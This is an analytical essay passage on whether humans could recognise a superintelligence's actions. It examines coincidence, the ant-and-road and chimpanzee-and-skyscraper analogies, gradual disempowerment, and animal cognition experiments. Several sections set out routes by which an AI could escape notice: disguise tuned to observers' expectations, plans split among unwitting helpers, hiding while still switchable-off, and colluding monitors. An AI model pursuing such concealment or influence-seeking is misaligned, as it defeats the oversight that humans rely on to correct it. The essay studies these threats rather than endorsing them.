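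People's response to a pattern also depends on how likely they thought the agent was beforehand. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the theory people currently favour, but not strongly enough for them to accept an alternative so improbable. They gave adults results from a supposed test of psychokinesis (moving things by thought) and from a test of genetic engineering. When the data supported both equally well, people called the psychokinesis results a coincidence and the genetic engineering results evidence. People found stronger psychokinesis results harder to dismiss.

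Someone who thinks a hidden superintelligence is about as likely as psychokinesis will therefore dismiss a pattern that would have convinced them of a human saboteur. The Hussites did not have this problem, because they knew that two superintelligences were in the buildings they were attacking. If a company announces that it has built a superintelligence, people will suspect it when odd things happen, and the third premise will no longer fit them well. The premise fits much better if nobody outside the company knows, or if everyone believes that the system is safely contained. People may also blame the wrong agent, such as a foreign government. That is a different mistake from seeing an accident, because they would still know that somebody had acted.

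All three premises are true in some circumstances, so unrecognised actions are possible. This doesn't show that they would be common, or that an agent could rely on them to achieve something large.

### Four routes

An action might escape recognition by any of four routes, which make different demands on the agent and on its observers.

| Route | What the agent needs | What the observers lack |
|---|---|---|
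| Missing concepts | Nothing special, not even a wish to hide | Any idea of such an agent or such a method |
| Disguise | A reason to hide, and a good model of what observers expect | Perhaps nothing |
| Dispersal | A way to coordinate many people or systems | A view of the whole |
| Speed or scale | An ability to act faster, more slowly, more widely or more finely than observers watch | Records at the right speed or scale |

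Comparisons with an ant beside a road or a chimpanzee before a skyscraper illustrate the first route. In its last lecture, Golem gives an example on a larger scale, suggesting that vast intelligences may have been rearranging nebulae for millions of years and that astronomers may have photographed the results. An astronomer looking at such a nebula would identify the type of radiation and stop there. According to Golem, the works of advanced intelligences become harder to tell from the cosmic background "not because of any dissembling measures but by the very nature of things". It argues that rigid, machine-like structures work less well as projects get larger, so the largest projects would contain nothing that looks like a machine.

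Golem adds that no observer can identify a phenomenon as the work of an intelligence if it is completely unfamiliar. That may be true, but few phenomena are completely unfamiliar. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) begins with stars across the galaxy flickering one at a time, about a second apart, as seen from Earth. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People spend years working out what the flickering encodes. Even the cautious thinkers who doubt that it is a message accept that something like intelligence is probably behind it, because the changes are so regular and their timing centres on Earth. The people in the story recognise an action even though they know nothing about the agent's world, goals or methods.

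The flickering is easier to recognise as deliberate because somebody meant it to reach people on Earth. The by-products of an activity unrelated to people might contain no exact ratios and no timing centred on Earth. Humans' lack of the right concepts is therefore most likely to matter when an agent is neither communicating nor dealing with them, and its effects have no regularities that they would think to look for.

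An agent can disguise its actions even from observers who have all the concepts they need to recognise them. In Kim and Schachner's experiment, Fred could have gone undetected by striking the bars exactly when a rolling ball would have struck them. Adults understood what Fred was, but this would not have helped them. An agent can use such a disguise only if it knows what its observers expect, and it will do so only if it has something to lose by being detected.

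A sufficiently powerful agent may have nothing to lose by being noticed. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual picture of the threat from superintelligence, in which systems carry out their plans either unnoticed or with great skill and power. Honest Annie belongs in the second group. The motive to hide is strongest for a system that can deceive people but that people could still switch off. Such a system might be less intelligent than the one it aims to become, which makes a perfect disguise less likely.

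The departure of Lem's two machines shows how hard it is to leave no trace. At 2:10 one morning, both buildings began to use more electricity. For nine minutes Golem drew 90 per cent of the power it was allowed, and Annie drew 40 per cent more than usual. Then consumption stopped. Apart from the machines' silence, the meter readings were the only sign that anything had happened that night, although some people claimed to have seen glowing craft land on the roof.

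The staff knew how much energy each machine normally used. They calculated that both machines had consumed the same amount of energy and concluded that this was neither an accident nor a defect. Someone who saw only the readings might have assumed an electrical fault. A month later, specialists found worn and faintly radioactive parts inside the machines, and most of them thought the damage was deliberate. The staff had recognised an action, but nobody ever found out where the machines had gone or whether they had destroyed themselves.

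Golem may not have been trying to hide that night, so the meter doesn't refute the narrator's claim that it could have hidden from the Hussites. No run of accidents could support that claim either, because if Golem's disguise were perfect, the plotters would see exactly what they would have seen if no machine had interfered.

An agent that works by dispersal has other people carry out its plan in small steps. People can see that each participant is acting on purpose, but they don't recognise that a single agent arranged the steps. In *That Alien Message*, an unsuspecting helper accepts money and a plausible story, then does a small task. If someone asked Anscombe's question, "Why are you doing that?", the helper's honest answer would not mention the plan.

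Large conspiracies tend to fail because somebody talks, as one of the Hussites did. This safeguard is weaker when a plan is dispersed among people who don't know it exists, because they can't reveal it. Investigators would instead have to compare the participants' accounts and notice that instructions or payments had a common source. They could do this without understanding the agent's purpose, but they would first need a reason to compare people who seem unconnected.

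The rest of Yudkowsky's story illustrates how speed could hide an action. The people in it discover that they are living in a simulation run by slower and less intelligent beings from another universe, who are trying to teach them words. People spend half a billion years learning the beings' psychology, gaining access to their internet and getting control of physical tools in their world. Three days pass for the beings, who "never suspected a thing". If their days are as long as ours, people have more than 1,900 years to think for every second that the beings experience.

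The beings miss most of what the people do, partly because the people are fast and partly because they pretend to be stupid and hide their actions. The beings do know that an agent exists, since they are talking to it. Speed also helps the people more with planning than with acting. They can prepare for centuries between two alien words, but they then have to wait while a slow helper carries out the task. The story ends soon after they get fast tools of their own, when the beings might be about to notice a great deal, though possibly too late to do anything about it.

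An agent can also work too slowly for anyone to notice. Golem imagines a weapon that harms only the descendants of the people it reaches. A country could decline over three or four generations without anyone suspecting an attack, because people would compare each year with the one before and find little change. Good records would partly help, since instruments can measure changes that are too fast or too slow for people to notice, as the electricity meters did for the nine minutes before Lem's machines fell silent. But somebody still has to read the measurements and know what normal ones look like.

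### When there is no single agent to recognise

People could also lose influence over the world to AI without any hidden agent acting against them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might begin. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't measure well, such as preventing crime. At first people notice and correct measures that stop tracking what they care about. As the systems become more complex, the corrections come to depend on automated trial and error. Christiano thinks there might never be a definite moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

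Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for more than a century, and they give people money to spend on what they want. If AI replaces most human workers, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this would only require individuals and institutions to follow their own incentives, without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event.

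From the inside, a gradual loss of human control that nobody planned could look just like a dispersed plan. Millions of people would take small steps for their own reasons, and together those steps would leave people with less control. Anyone who blamed a mastermind would be raising a false alarm. Looking for departures from the normal course of events would also be of little use, because the loss of control would come from ordinary events. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures of human influence instead, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of economic output that goes to AI.

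In the second half of Christiano's account, training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that serves them. These might be separate programs, or patterns spread across an economy of interacting agents. If many of them stopped cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, the result could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary cascade of failures in fragile, interconnected systems. Some events in the cascade would be actions and others malfunctions. Christiano says that no clear line separates a system whose measure of success has broken down from one that was never pursuing that measure, so investigators might be unable to tell which were which, even afterwards.

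Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios underestimate people because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, conflict and changes in what people think AI is for. Jedlička doubts that societies would fail to reflect on changes this large, and expects that anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

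That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people would drift into powerlessness without comment, which is not quite Christiano's view. He expects a widespread but vague sense that something is wrong, popular demands for reform that are mostly badly aimed, and countries that hold back falling behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues also think that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, but add that rising prosperity could hide how much influence people had lost. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether people could act on what they noticed, which even a loud public argument about AI would not settle.

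## Ants and roads

The ant beside a road is probably the best-known illustration of an observer who lacks the concepts to recognise an action. An ant can cross a road with no idea that anybody built it, and humans might likewise fail to recognise what a superintelligence is doing. But most of the people who made the comparison famous used it to make a different point, and it supports some conclusions much better than others.

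### From a picnic to a highway

In *Roadside Picnic*, a 1972 novel by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens stop briefly on Earth and leave behind six dangerous areas, the Zones, full of strange objects. A physicist named Valentine Pillman compares their visit to a picnic. A car pulls off a country road, young people camp for the night, and in the morning they leave behind spark plugs, apple cores and a monkey wrench. Pillman describes the witnesses as "animals, birds, and insects" and doesn't single out ants. They watch all night in horror, so they know that somebody is there, even if the litter means nothing to them.

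People in the novel are in a similar position. Nobody saw the visitors, but the six Zones lie along a smooth curve, as if someone had fired shots at the turning Earth from the direction of the star Deneb. When Pillman's companion asks whether the visitors even noticed humanity, Pillman says not to be too disappointed. The picnic is therefore a story about indifference, in which people can't explain the objects they find but know that somebody left them. Pillman also mentions a rival theory that comes closer to an unrecognised action. In that theory, the aliens are still in the Zones studying people, and "we're actually in contact as we speak, we just don't know it".

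Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, describes a radio conversation with the physicist Michio Kaku about civilisations that use the energy of an entire galaxy. The site's author thought that such a civilisation in our own galaxy would be "blindingly obvious". Kaku disagreed. He said that ants living next to a superhighway would not realise it was alien technology, and at most would be looking for other ants, perhaps bigger ones. This is the site's paraphrase, so Kaku's own words may have differed.

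Kaku has also used ants to explain why aliens might not bother to contact us. In *Prof. Kaku's approach on why we haven't met intelligent E.T. life*, a Physics Forums user, Mentat, recalled a taped lecture, perhaps from 1989, in which Kaku asked whether anyone who sees an anthill feels compelled to bend down and teach the ants science and philosophy. In that version, Kaku does not discuss whether the ants would notice a visitor. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams raised the question of recognition more directly, asking whether an ant could tell a highway from the natural environment. The commenter guessed that it could not, because the only artificial things ants know are the chemical trails of other ants.

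The best-known versions about AI came later. In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from Reddit users, including a teacher who asked what to tell students about AI. Hawking replied that the real risk was competence, not malice, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He wrote that the teacher was probably not "an evil ant-hater", but that anyone in charge of a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill that happened to be in the region. UPI (2015) reported the answer on 8 October, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows that Hawking's last book repeated it almost word for word. To convey the size of the gap in intelligence, Hawking suggested that machines might one day exceed us by more than we exceed snails, as quoted in Quartz's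 *Robots aren't just taking our jobs, they're making society more unequal*.

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris used the example of a building instead of a dam. In his June talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) said that people don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them. But when ants seriously get in the way of a goal, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Harris worried that machines could treat people with similar disregard.

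According to Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, Elon Musk's road-building comparison appears in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary he was promoting in April 2018. *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes the line, "We don't hate ants, we're just building a road." In Tony's transcript, in *Elon Musk Podcast*, the journalist Kara Swisher asked about the comparison and reminded Musk that he had once said AI would treat people like house cats. Musk answered that he had only been pointing out that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us", and called this "a risk not a prediction".

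Hawking, Harris and Musk all warned about a builder that does harm without hatred. None of them said in these passages that people would fail to notice the building work. Kaku did make a claim about noticing, but it was about aliens, who might have been at work long before anyone on Earth was looking.

### How far the analogy reaches

The picture combines three claims: the builders are indifferent to the ants, the ants are powerless to stop them, and the ants do not know that anyone is building. Someone who accepts one claim can easily come to accept all three, although each needs its own support.

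An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case and draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar one. It has this form:

1. The familiar case has a certain feature, and something else is also true of it.
2. The unfamiliar case has the same feature.
3. So the same thing is probably true of the unfamiliar case.

The argument is only as good as the connection between the feature and the conclusion. Suppose a drug poisons mice by blocking a channel in their heart cells. If people have the same channel, that is a reason to expect the drug to poison them too. The fact that mice have tails is irrelevant, but the conclusion would be weaker if people, unlike mice, had a liver enzyme that destroys the drug before it reaches the heart. A difference that weakens the conclusion in this way is a disanalogy, and it can undermine one conclusion without affecting another.

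Musk's point about hatred barely depends on how closely ants resemble people. Road builders destroy ants without hating them, and this one counterexample refutes the general rule that agents destroy only what they hate. Anyone who believes that only a hateful agent would destroy us is relying on that rule.

The large gap in intelligence between humans and ants does not explain why builders ignore ants, so a similar gap is not enough to predict that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. People of similar intelligence treat ants very differently, and the same person may step over ants on the pavement and flood them for a reservoir. How people treat ants depends on what they want. Whether an AI system would be indifferent likewise depends on its goals. Its developers at least try to influence those goals, whereas ants had no say in human goals, but this difference is reassuring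 only to the extent that the developers succeed.

Indifference also limits what the analogy can show about recognition, because an indifferent builder has no reason to hide. A road crew does not disguise its road to fool the ants. If people failed to recognise such a builder, it would be because they lacked the necessary concepts. A system has reason to disguise its work mainly while people can still interfere, and then they are not as powerless as the ants. The analogy therefore fits badly with stories about a superintelligence that hides.

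### Whether ants have anything to offer

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people rather than kill them, a common answer is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argued that this answer misunderstands why people don't. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't just take. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry adhesive to cracks that nobody can reach, and people could not get this work by force.

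Grace estimated what it would cost to pay the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need about 2 kilograms of food. That much sugar costs around $3, and Grace raised the wage to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. For $5 a day, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the cafeteria's daily crumbs, since those probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. The numbers are rough guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the ants to be too expensive.

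Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what to do or that a reward will follow, and ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very crude message would help both sides, such as telling ants that if they left a house at once, they would get a plate of honey in the garden. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply. Grace also considers the objection that a superintelligence would have so many concepts people lack that it would find them as hard to talk to as they find ants. She thinks this is unlikely to matter, because a useful bargain needs only a few simple concepts that both sides share.

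Some readers of the essay objected that people can communicate with dogs, yet breed and own them and seldom bargain with them, and that beekeepers take honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. Others thought Grace had mistaken a limit on thinking for a limit on communication. Ants that agreed to leave the kitchen might be back in a week because they cannot plan or keep to an agreement, and people might similarly fail to keep their side of a bargain with a superintelligence.

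The most serious objection is that an advanced AI could build machines to do anything people do, at lower cost. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but this doesn't protect the weaker party if the stronger one would gain more by taking its land and materials. Grace conceded that people might eventually have no skills that AI systems lack, but noted that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. The objections seem right about the long run, but they don't support the original comparison, because ants do have useful skills and people still can't trade with them.

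Communication matters for recognising another agent as well as for trading with it. Grace observed that people can't warn ants to get out of the way. If people could, the ants would learn that somebody was coming. A superintelligence could tell people what it was building, so they would remain ignorant only if it chose not to tell them or they didn't believe it.

A superintelligence could also deceive people, as people already deceive ants with poisoned bait. Worker ants mistake the bait for food and carry it home, and the colony dies. This is a better example of an unrecognised action than the road, because the ants handle the evidence and take it for something ordinary. It also doesn't require technology far beyond the ants' understanding, since the manufacturer only has to know what ants like to eat. But people lay bait only for ants that are a nuisance, and they do so because the ants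 are hard to get rid of one at a time.

### The anteater farm

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reversed the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He wanted to know what it would mean to align a superintelligence, that is, to make it do what people want. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could have thought of, so he imagined that ants had somehow got humans to serve them and wrote a series of short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

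In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they farm anteaters. The farms cover a large part of the land, and the humans drop each anteater right beside a colony so that they can spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. The ants don't understand what is going on, and the humans could not explain it, because ants cannot grasp what an anteater farm is.

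Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, in which people wonder why they didn't see it coming. With a real superintelligence, he suggests, we may "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us". That remark could cover two failures. The ants might know that the humans were up to something but be unable to work out what. Or they might blame the anteaters and regard the humans as their protectors, without recognising each release as something the humans did. The story allows either reading, but the second is more alarming because the ants would have no reason to want the humans gone.

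People in the ants' place would have a better chance. They could become suspicious without imagining a farm, by noticing that anteaters had become far more common since the protectors arrived and always appeared where somebody was waiting with a spear. Investigators have caught firefighters in much the same scheme, lighting fires in order to put them out, but those firefighters were no cleverer than the investigators.

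In another memoir, the ants take the precaution of letting humans perform only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the nest. This rules out anteater farms, but also the development of a drug against the fungus that is killing the ants, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that the rule might not prevent abuse, because humans could lead healthy ants towards anteaters and then rescue them. The ants would recognise that a human was leading them but not know why. If AI systems were allowed to do only what people recognise, people could likewise fail to understand the purpose of those actions.

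Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy breaks down because ants and humans both evolved, whereas AI is "of our own creation", and ants could never have brought about the situation he describes. He sets this difference aside because he is asking what an aligned world would look like, not how to reach one. The difference matters more when asking whether people would recognise a superintelligence at work, because the makers of a system know a good deal about it that bystanders don't.

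Conitzer also considers the possibility that the gap will never be so wide, because language and culture, with some help from AI, may let human understanding keep growing, while ants are stuck at one level. He finds this fairly plausible but doubts that anyone can be confident of it, because people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. This example may be a warning that people could fail to explain what a superintelligence does, but it also gives some reason to hope that they could detect it. Physicists knew for decades that atoms give off light only at certain wavelengths before anyone could say why.

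### What people have that ants lack

People have several advantages over ants in recognising an agent. Defenders of the analogy can reply that many of these advantages might shrink as an AI system becomes more capable.

| What people have | How it helps | How a wider gap could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Witnesses in different places can compare what they saw | The system could join the conversation and mislead them |
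| Instruments | People can measure things they cannot sense | The system could run the instruments, or act where nobody is measuring |
| Records | People can look up what was normal before the system existed | The system could keep the records, or alter them |
| A concept of agency | People can ask whether somebody did this | It is hard to see how it could |
| A part in making the system | People know that it exists and can examine it | Later systems, designed by AI, might be unlike any that people have studied |

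The biggest difference between Kaku's highway and AI is that people were keeping records long before AI existed. An ant that hatches beside a highway has never known the place without one, so the asphalt is part of its normal surroundings. Astronomers would be in much the same position if aliens had rearranged the galaxy a million years ago. A superintelligence's effects, by contrast, would begin as changes to a world people had already described.

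Records can reveal a pattern even when each event in it looks like an accident. In *Roadside Picnic*, Pillman describes a barber who lived through the Visit and later moves to Detroit. Within a year, more than 90 per cent of his customers are dead, from car crashes, falls, gang violence and drowning in shallow water. Fires from faulty wiring in the city rise to three and a half times their usual number. Similar disasters follow wherever such emigrants settle, in proportion to how many arrive, but people who moved to the area after the Visit have no such effect when they leave. Ants could not have discovered this pattern, because finding it requires death certificates and someone to compare cities. Yet Pillman can't tell from the figures whether anybody intends the deaths, which might be a side effect of whatever the visitors left behind. His companion had heard of the figures and assumed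 that officials were exaggerating them to justify banning emigration.

The difference in concepts weakens the analogy most. Some ants clear their own roads, removing small obstacles ahead of workers that are carrying a large load home. One ant cleared 64 in a row. After 83 controlled experiments, researchers who were at first inclined to see this as foresight concluded that the ants were responding to chemical signals without understanding the wider task. Such an ant could clear away gravel dropped by a road crew without having any concept of a crew.

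If ants lack any general idea of someone acting for a purpose, they would fail to recognise the road builders even if the builders were only slightly more intelligent than ants, so the size of the gap would not explain their failure. People do have that idea, and they apply it to strangers, animals and imaginary beings whose aims they don't know.

A defender of the analogy can answer that ants lack the concept of an agent because they are so simple, and that people may lack some further concept that a superintelligence would think obvious. That may be true, but people already have the concept of an agent, and it applies to a superintelligence if it pursues goals at all. They could still fail to find the goals, or never think to look for them.

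The defender has a stronger case on the other advantages in the table, because people could come to depend on AI for all of them. Harris pointed out that a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at a leading university, but thinking a million times faster, would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. People could not check that much work themselves, so they would probably ask other machines to check it and summarise the results. If those machines were unreliable, or were working with the system they were supposed to watch, people could have every instrument and record in the table and still not see what was happening. That danger comes from handing observation over to machines, and it could arise while the gap in intelligence was still far smaller than the one between people and ants.

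## Chimpanzees and skyscrapers

Chimpanzees, like people, are much better than ants at recognising agents, but a chimpanzee might still not realise that someone built a skyscraper. If so, knowing what an agent is would not be enough to recognise what agents have done.

The writer Tim Urban popularised this comparison in an essay about AI on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). Urban wrote that a chimpanzee can get to know people and skyscrapers but will never understand that people built the skyscrapers, or that anyone could. In its world, "anything that huge is part of nature, period". Urban attributed this to a small difference in the quality of intelligence, not its speed, so a chimpanzee would still fail if its brain ran thousands of times faster. His comparison is probably the clearest popular description of an unrecognised action.

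Urban has drawn several conclusions about people from the example. The essay concludes that we could never comprehend what even a slightly superintelligent machine can do. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Urban said we "might not even be able to understand what it did". Both remarks are about unexplained actions. In Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, Urban draws the conclusion that matches the skyscraper, writing that we would not even understand "that it did it", however hard the machine tried to explain.

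Urban therefore makes an empirical claim about chimpanzees and extends it to people. He cites no research for the claim, and it might not hold for people even if it is true of chimpanzees.

### Unwilling or unable

An animal that responds sensibly when somebody opens a box may be responding only to the open box, not to the person's intention. To test whether animals are sensitive to intentions, researchers compare actions with the same result but different purposes. Call, Hare and colleagues did this with twelve zoo chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004). A person passed each chimpanzee pieces of fruit through a hole in a transparent panel and occasionally failed to hand one over.

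Sometimes the person was unwilling to hand over the food, and stared at it, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. At other times the person tried to hand it over but couldn't, for example because they dropped it or the opening was too small. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that the researchers paired each unwilling action with two similar-looking failures. The chimpanzees had no training for the test, and overall they did more and left earlier when the person was unwilling.

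The separate comparisons are less tidy. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, summarise those that involved teasing:

| Chimpanzees' behaviour | Teasing compared with dropping the food | Teasing compared with a blocked opening |
|---|---|---|
| Begging and assertive behaviour | No significant difference | More when teased |
| Leaving the testing station | Sooner when teased | No significant difference |

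The chimpanzees distinguished teasing from both kinds of failure, but they showed this through a different behaviour in each case. The study tested only twelve animals, so it could easily have missed real differences. Researchers have since found that capuchin monkeys, horses, Tonkean macaques and grey parrots also react differently to unwilling and unable people, though they tested only six capuchins and three parrots. Human infants begin to do so at about nine months.

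Experiments with dogs were larger. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 pet dogs. Each dog first learned that it could walk round the end of a transparent partition. An experimenter fed the dog through a gap in the partition, then pulled the food back on purpose, dropped it, or found the gap closed. Each time, the food ended up on the floor on her side. The researchers expected dogs to hesitate before fetching food she meant to keep, but not before fetching food she had meant to give them.

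The dogs behaved as predicted. Of the average dog's total waiting time across the three conditions, 43 per cent came after the experimenter withheld the food on purpose, 32 per cent after she dropped it and 25 per cent when the gap was closed. But she said "ha-ha!" when withholding the food, "oops!" when dropping it and "oh!" when the gap was closed, so the dogs might have responded to her voice. She also knew which condition she was performing and could have given other cues without meaning to. Pet dogs have years of experience with people who give or withhold food, and may have learned which gestures mean they won't get any.

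Völter and colleagues removed some of these cues. Their experimenter stayed silent, wore a mask and kept a neutral expression. The 48 dogs could not reach her side, so a dog that still expected food had a reason to stay close. The dogs spent more time away from her when she teased them than when she dropped the food, and a second experiment with 48 other dogs gave the same result. However, they spent even more time away when a panel blocked the holes, although she acted as if she wanted to feed them. The dogs therefore seem to have responded to their chances of getting food as well as to her apparent intentions.

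The second experiment also tested whether the dogs formed a lasting opinion of two women, one who had teased them and one who had been clumsy. When both women stood still in the room, 47 per cent of the dogs went to the clumsy one first. When each woman pointed to a different bowl, the dogs chose the clumsy one's bowl 46 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

Other tests with apes have given mixed results. Canteloup and Meunier (2017) describe an experiment in which a marker showed which box contained food. The experimenter deliberately placed the marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children all chose the deliberately marked box more often, but another team found no such effect in a similar test with chimpanzees. The review *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions* (Goumas, Lee and colleagues,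 2020) cites a study in which chimpanzees did not learn to stop begging for food from people who were physically unable to use their limbs.

These findings are fairly good evidence that chimpanzees and dogs can tell whether a person in front of them is withholding food on purpose. It is less clear how they do it. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that animals can reason about other individuals' goals, but their knowledge of agents is shallow and tied to concrete features of the world. Urban could accept all of this, since the chimpanzee in the essay knows what a human is.

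### From an object to its maker

In these experiments the animals could watch a hand move. In Urban's example the chimpanzee sees only a finished building. To recognise it as somebody's work, the chimpanzee would have to infer an agent who left long ago. Evidence that chimpanzees can perceive a person acting therefore can't settle whether they can recognise what an absent person made. A superintelligence might put people in the same position as Urban's chimpanzee, because it may have no visible body and they might meet it only through its effects.

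Chimpanzees make tools, so they have some practical experience of changing an object to suit a purpose. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* concludes that it is still unclear whether chimpanzees represent tools as a kind of thing, as people do when they think of a hammer as made for hammering. Three-year-old children understand that a tool is for something, but children don't grasp that a designer made it for that purpose until they are about six, according to *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees* (Gruber, Frick and colleagues, 2019).

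Gruber and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees and children would group tools together without training. An experimenter opened a plastic box by pushing down a window with a hammer and by cutting through tape with a pizza slicer. He also held a stick and a wedge against the box, which had no effect. Participants then saw one of the four objects and had to pick its match from two others. Usually one of the two was identical to the sample. In occasional test trials neither was, and participants had to choose between a tool and an object that had done nothing. Someone who had noticed what the objects were for would match the hammer with the pizza slicer.

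One of the six chimpanzees did this consistently, as did about 40 per cent of the children, who were between seven and eleven. Only one child under eight succeeded. Failing the test doesn't show that the other five chimpanzees had no concept of a tool, because most of the children failed too, and children of that age certainly know that people make hammers. The chimpanzees may have failed for the same reason as many of the children, who perhaps didn't think of matching by function. The successful chimpanzee grouped the objects by what they did, which doesn't show that it had any idea where they came from.

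Other experiments test whether animals can work out an unseen event from the traces it leaves. In *What happened?*, Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) covered two cups with foil. Behind a barrier, an experimenter pushed food through the foil on one cup and poked a hole in the other with a stick. She removed the barrier after each step, so an observer could tell which hole had appeared when. To find the food, the observer had to work out which hole the food had made.

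With extra practice, the nineteen capuchin monkeys could use the holes to find the food. They did worse when the experimenter reversed the order of the two steps, which suggests that some had learned a simpler rule, such as choosing the first cup to change. But they did better with torn foil than when the experimenter swapped one cover for another with a different pattern, so they may have understood something about how food tears foil. Four-year-old children coped with the reversed order from the first trial. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* reports similar evidence for apes, which had to judge whether a covered breadstick was whole from the way it moved.

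These animals had to infer what had happened, but not that anybody was involved, because the experimenter was there all along. Goumas and colleagues describe an experiment with New Caledonian crows that came closer to testing whether animals can infer that somebody is involved. A stick poked out of a hiding place beside a feeder, where it could hit a feeding bird. In some trials the crows saw a person enter the hiding place before the stick moved and leave afterwards. In others they saw nobody enter or leave. The crows were much more cautious after the trials in which they saw nobody enter, and the experimenters concluded that in the other trials the birds had attributed the stick's movement to the hidden person. But every crow had the trials with a person first, so its growing experience of the stick might explain the difference.

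A human artefact may also look like the wrong kind of agent. *Preliminary evidence for one-trial social learning of vervet monkey alarm calling* reports that green monkeys immediately gave calls resembling eagle alarm calls when a drone flew over, although researchers had never heard them give alarm calls to birds of prey. The monkeys were right to treat the drone as more than scenery, but the agent controlling it was a person on the ground. A skyscraper wouldn't give them the same cue because it doesn't move.

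None of these experiments shows whether a chimpanzee could recognise a building as something people made. Urban's claim is plausible, particularly for a chimpanzee that has seen only the finished building. The word "never" is harder to justify, since it would also cover a chimpanzee that had watched workers build it floor by floor. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, warns against inferring that animals cannot do something just because they don't do it, and gives examples of chimpanzees that have the mental abilities for a behaviour but don't show it in everyday life.

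A chimpanzee also probably doesn't take the skyscraper for part of nature. People who mistake a burial mound for a hill know that mounds can be built, and wrongly judge that this one wasn't. An animal with no idea that large things can be built doesn't make that mistake, because it has never considered where the skyscraper came from. It fails to recognise that someone acted, but it doesn't attribute the result to nature, which people might do with a superintelligence's work.

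### One pair of species

Even if Urban is right about chimpanzees, humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, raises this objection to the related argument that a superintelligence would dominate people as people dominate chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they do not control the leopards' future, and leopards sometimes kill them. Human dominance over chimpanzees is therefore a "sample size of 1". It may depend on some special difference between humans and all other animals, and AI may or may not differ from humans in a comparable way.

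The objection also applies to recognition, but the sample is hard to enlarge because no other species builds anything like a skyscraper. Beavers are a partial comparison. A deer that drinks from a beaver pond probably does not know that beavers made it, though beavers are not obviously more intelligent than deer. If so, one animal can fail to recognise another's work without a large gap in intelligence between them.

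Several people in the discussion suggested that culture sets humans apart because it lets them accumulate knowledge over generations. *Homo sapiens* existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a city, and nobody could design a skyscraper today without knowledge inherited from other people. Some contributors thought AI could gain a similar advantage over humans, since it can absorb far more text than anyone could read and can copy itself. Another replied that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so humans and AI would differ only in how fast they accumulate it.

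If the chimpanzee's problem is that it has no access to human culture, people are in a very different position, because they can look up who built a skyscraper or ask a neighbour.

### People in the chimpanzee's place

If chimpanzees can't recognise skyscrapers as built, the reason may be that the builders' abilities are too far beyond their own. A superintelligence with abilities far beyond ours might then leave us equally unaware. Or chimpanzees may lack, as ants do, an idea they would need to recognise even a garden shed as built. Urban assumes the first explanation. One could test it by showing chimpanzees objects only slightly beyond their own skill, such as a knotted rope, and seeing whether they treat the objects as somebody's work.

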